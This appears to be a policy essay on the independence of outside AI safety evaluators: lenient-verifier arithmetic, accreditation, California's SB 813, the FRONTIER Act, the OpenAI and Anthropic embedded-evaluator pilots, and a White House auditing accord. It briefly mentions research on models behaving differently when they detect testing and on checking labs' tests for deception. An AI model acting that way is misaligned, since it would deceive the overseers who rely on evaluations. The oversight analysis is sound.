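Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw, as in the earlier example, and the government licenses ten verifiers whose chances of finding and reporting a flaw range evenly from 50% to 95%. If every developer picks the most lenient verifier, a model with a clean report has an 11.1% chance of a serious flaw. If the government instead assigns verifiers at random, with the same licences and fees, the average chance of finding and reporting a flaw is 72.5%, and the risk after a clean report falls to 6.4%.

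Supporters' answer is to have someone check the verifiers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who accepts that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". He wants accreditors to oversee the verifiers and enforce common rules. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation before any other part of the system, because clients can't tell which firms are competent.

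Accreditation should remove incompetent firms and some dishonest ones. It does less about a competent firm that gives the client the benefit of every doubt, because each of the firm's judgements can be within the rules. Sullivan and Brown also sell the kind of service that accreditation would make more credible. Their experience is still useful, and Brown's complaint about clients doesn't make his industry look good.

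Hadfield's version offers stronger protection in principle, because a government could withdraw the licence of a verifier whose clients turned out to be unsafe. That works for frequent harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, but poorly for a catastrophe that might happen once in 50 years, since a lenient verifier and a strict one would usually have the same clean record. Ball's comparison with banking also leaves out that bank examiners work for public agencies, and that a bank can't simply replace one after a harsh report.

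A licensing agency could assign private verifiers to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factory auditors, instead of letting developers choose their own. Developers could object to an assignment only on grounds such as security. Verifiers would then compete to keep their licences rather than to win clients.

### What the laws and bills say

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of evaluator with the developer. Connecticut's law, for example, lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers for a multiyear pilot. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.

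The official record shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, although the essay in AI Frontiers says it failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date and chapter. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

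The bill changed a lot before it became law. The essay describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. A later version, according to a California Assembly committee paper, would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted law includes neither the protection from lawsuits nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

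SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgement, so it could limit a verifier's income from any one client. The working groups that advise the agency will include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, which gives developers some influence over the rules for their own evaluators.

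SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier or require the assessments to be published. But designated verifiers must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

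Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

| Law, bill or code | Status | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; voluntary | The developer, from verifiers that the state designates | The developer may pay market rates |
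| California AB 1405 | Law | Apparently the client, with auditors on a state registry | Apparently the client |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | The developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Typically the developer |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary for developers that sign | The developer, if it can find qualified evaluators | Left to the parties |

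These measures differ more in who sees the results. Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of their audits, while verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would report to the federal government. A regulator that reads full reports can notice when one is suspiciously mild, especially if the reports cover several developers. But it can only compare evaluators that developers chose to hire.

### The promise to embed evaluators

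On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same promise. Neither pledge gave an outside body the power to choose the evaluators, and CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled who would fund them, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

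The case for embedding evaluators is that a short test before launch comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by questioning a model.

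Anthropic has chosen its own evaluators. It pays Accenture, but METR takes no fee. The company's strongest published example of outside access, METR's November assessment, doesn't count towards the pledge. In a reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the work began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it.

OpenAI also selected its four embedded assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining whether the company's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.

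Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds for objecting to a person. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

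Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that the danger lies in such models, the public won't see some of the findings that make embedding an evaluator worthwhile. The board's safety committee will get the complete report. That is better than leaving it with the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's parent organisation.

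Critics have mostly objected to the limits on the assessors' access. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees with complaints about OpenAI.

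OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which gives some support to that expectation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI had fired, wrote that embedded auditing fails if auditors are "hired to do a specific job".

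What evaluators are asked to examine matters as much as the access they get. thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower, covering one large training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A fund or regulator with the power to choose the questions could have asked for the broad survey, but it would still have needed OpenAI to provide access to its systems.

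Goodfire's case shows that a fee may be an evaluator's smallest financial tie to a developer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. If pleasing OpenAI raised the chance of such a sale by one percentage point, that increase would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners, far more than an assessment would normally earn. Goodfire's refusal makes this less of a worry, but rules on independence should cover offers to buy the evaluator as well as payments to it.

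Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI might have good reasons to choose Apollo, since the paper cites earlier research in which the two studied how models behave when they detect that someone is testing them. Someone outside OpenAI might make the same choice, but readers could then be more confident that Apollo got the job for its skill.

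### The White House accord

Six technology companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists its four layers. Each company agrees to put internal controls on its models, set up a team to run those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee both the team and the auditor.

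The auditor reports to the board committee, so it can bypass managers who don't want to hear bad news. But directors also have a duty to the company and may own its shares. The accord is voluntary and says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

It also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai points out that it sets no qualifications and no rules on conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm that had helped design a developer's safeguards could apparently audit them later. The gap Desai describes is real, though her own firm would benefit from stricter qualifications.

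The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. This might fill the gap, but they would be writing the rules for their own auditors. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could also raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A public body could write the same standards with less legal risk and less reason to make them easy to meet.

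OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. That is hard to dispute because the accord's terms are so loose. They don't require employee-level access, so OpenAI could keep its promise to the White House without providing the access Altman promised.

On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. The companies are to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The December deadline is only for hiring the auditor, and the announced timetable gives no date for a public report.
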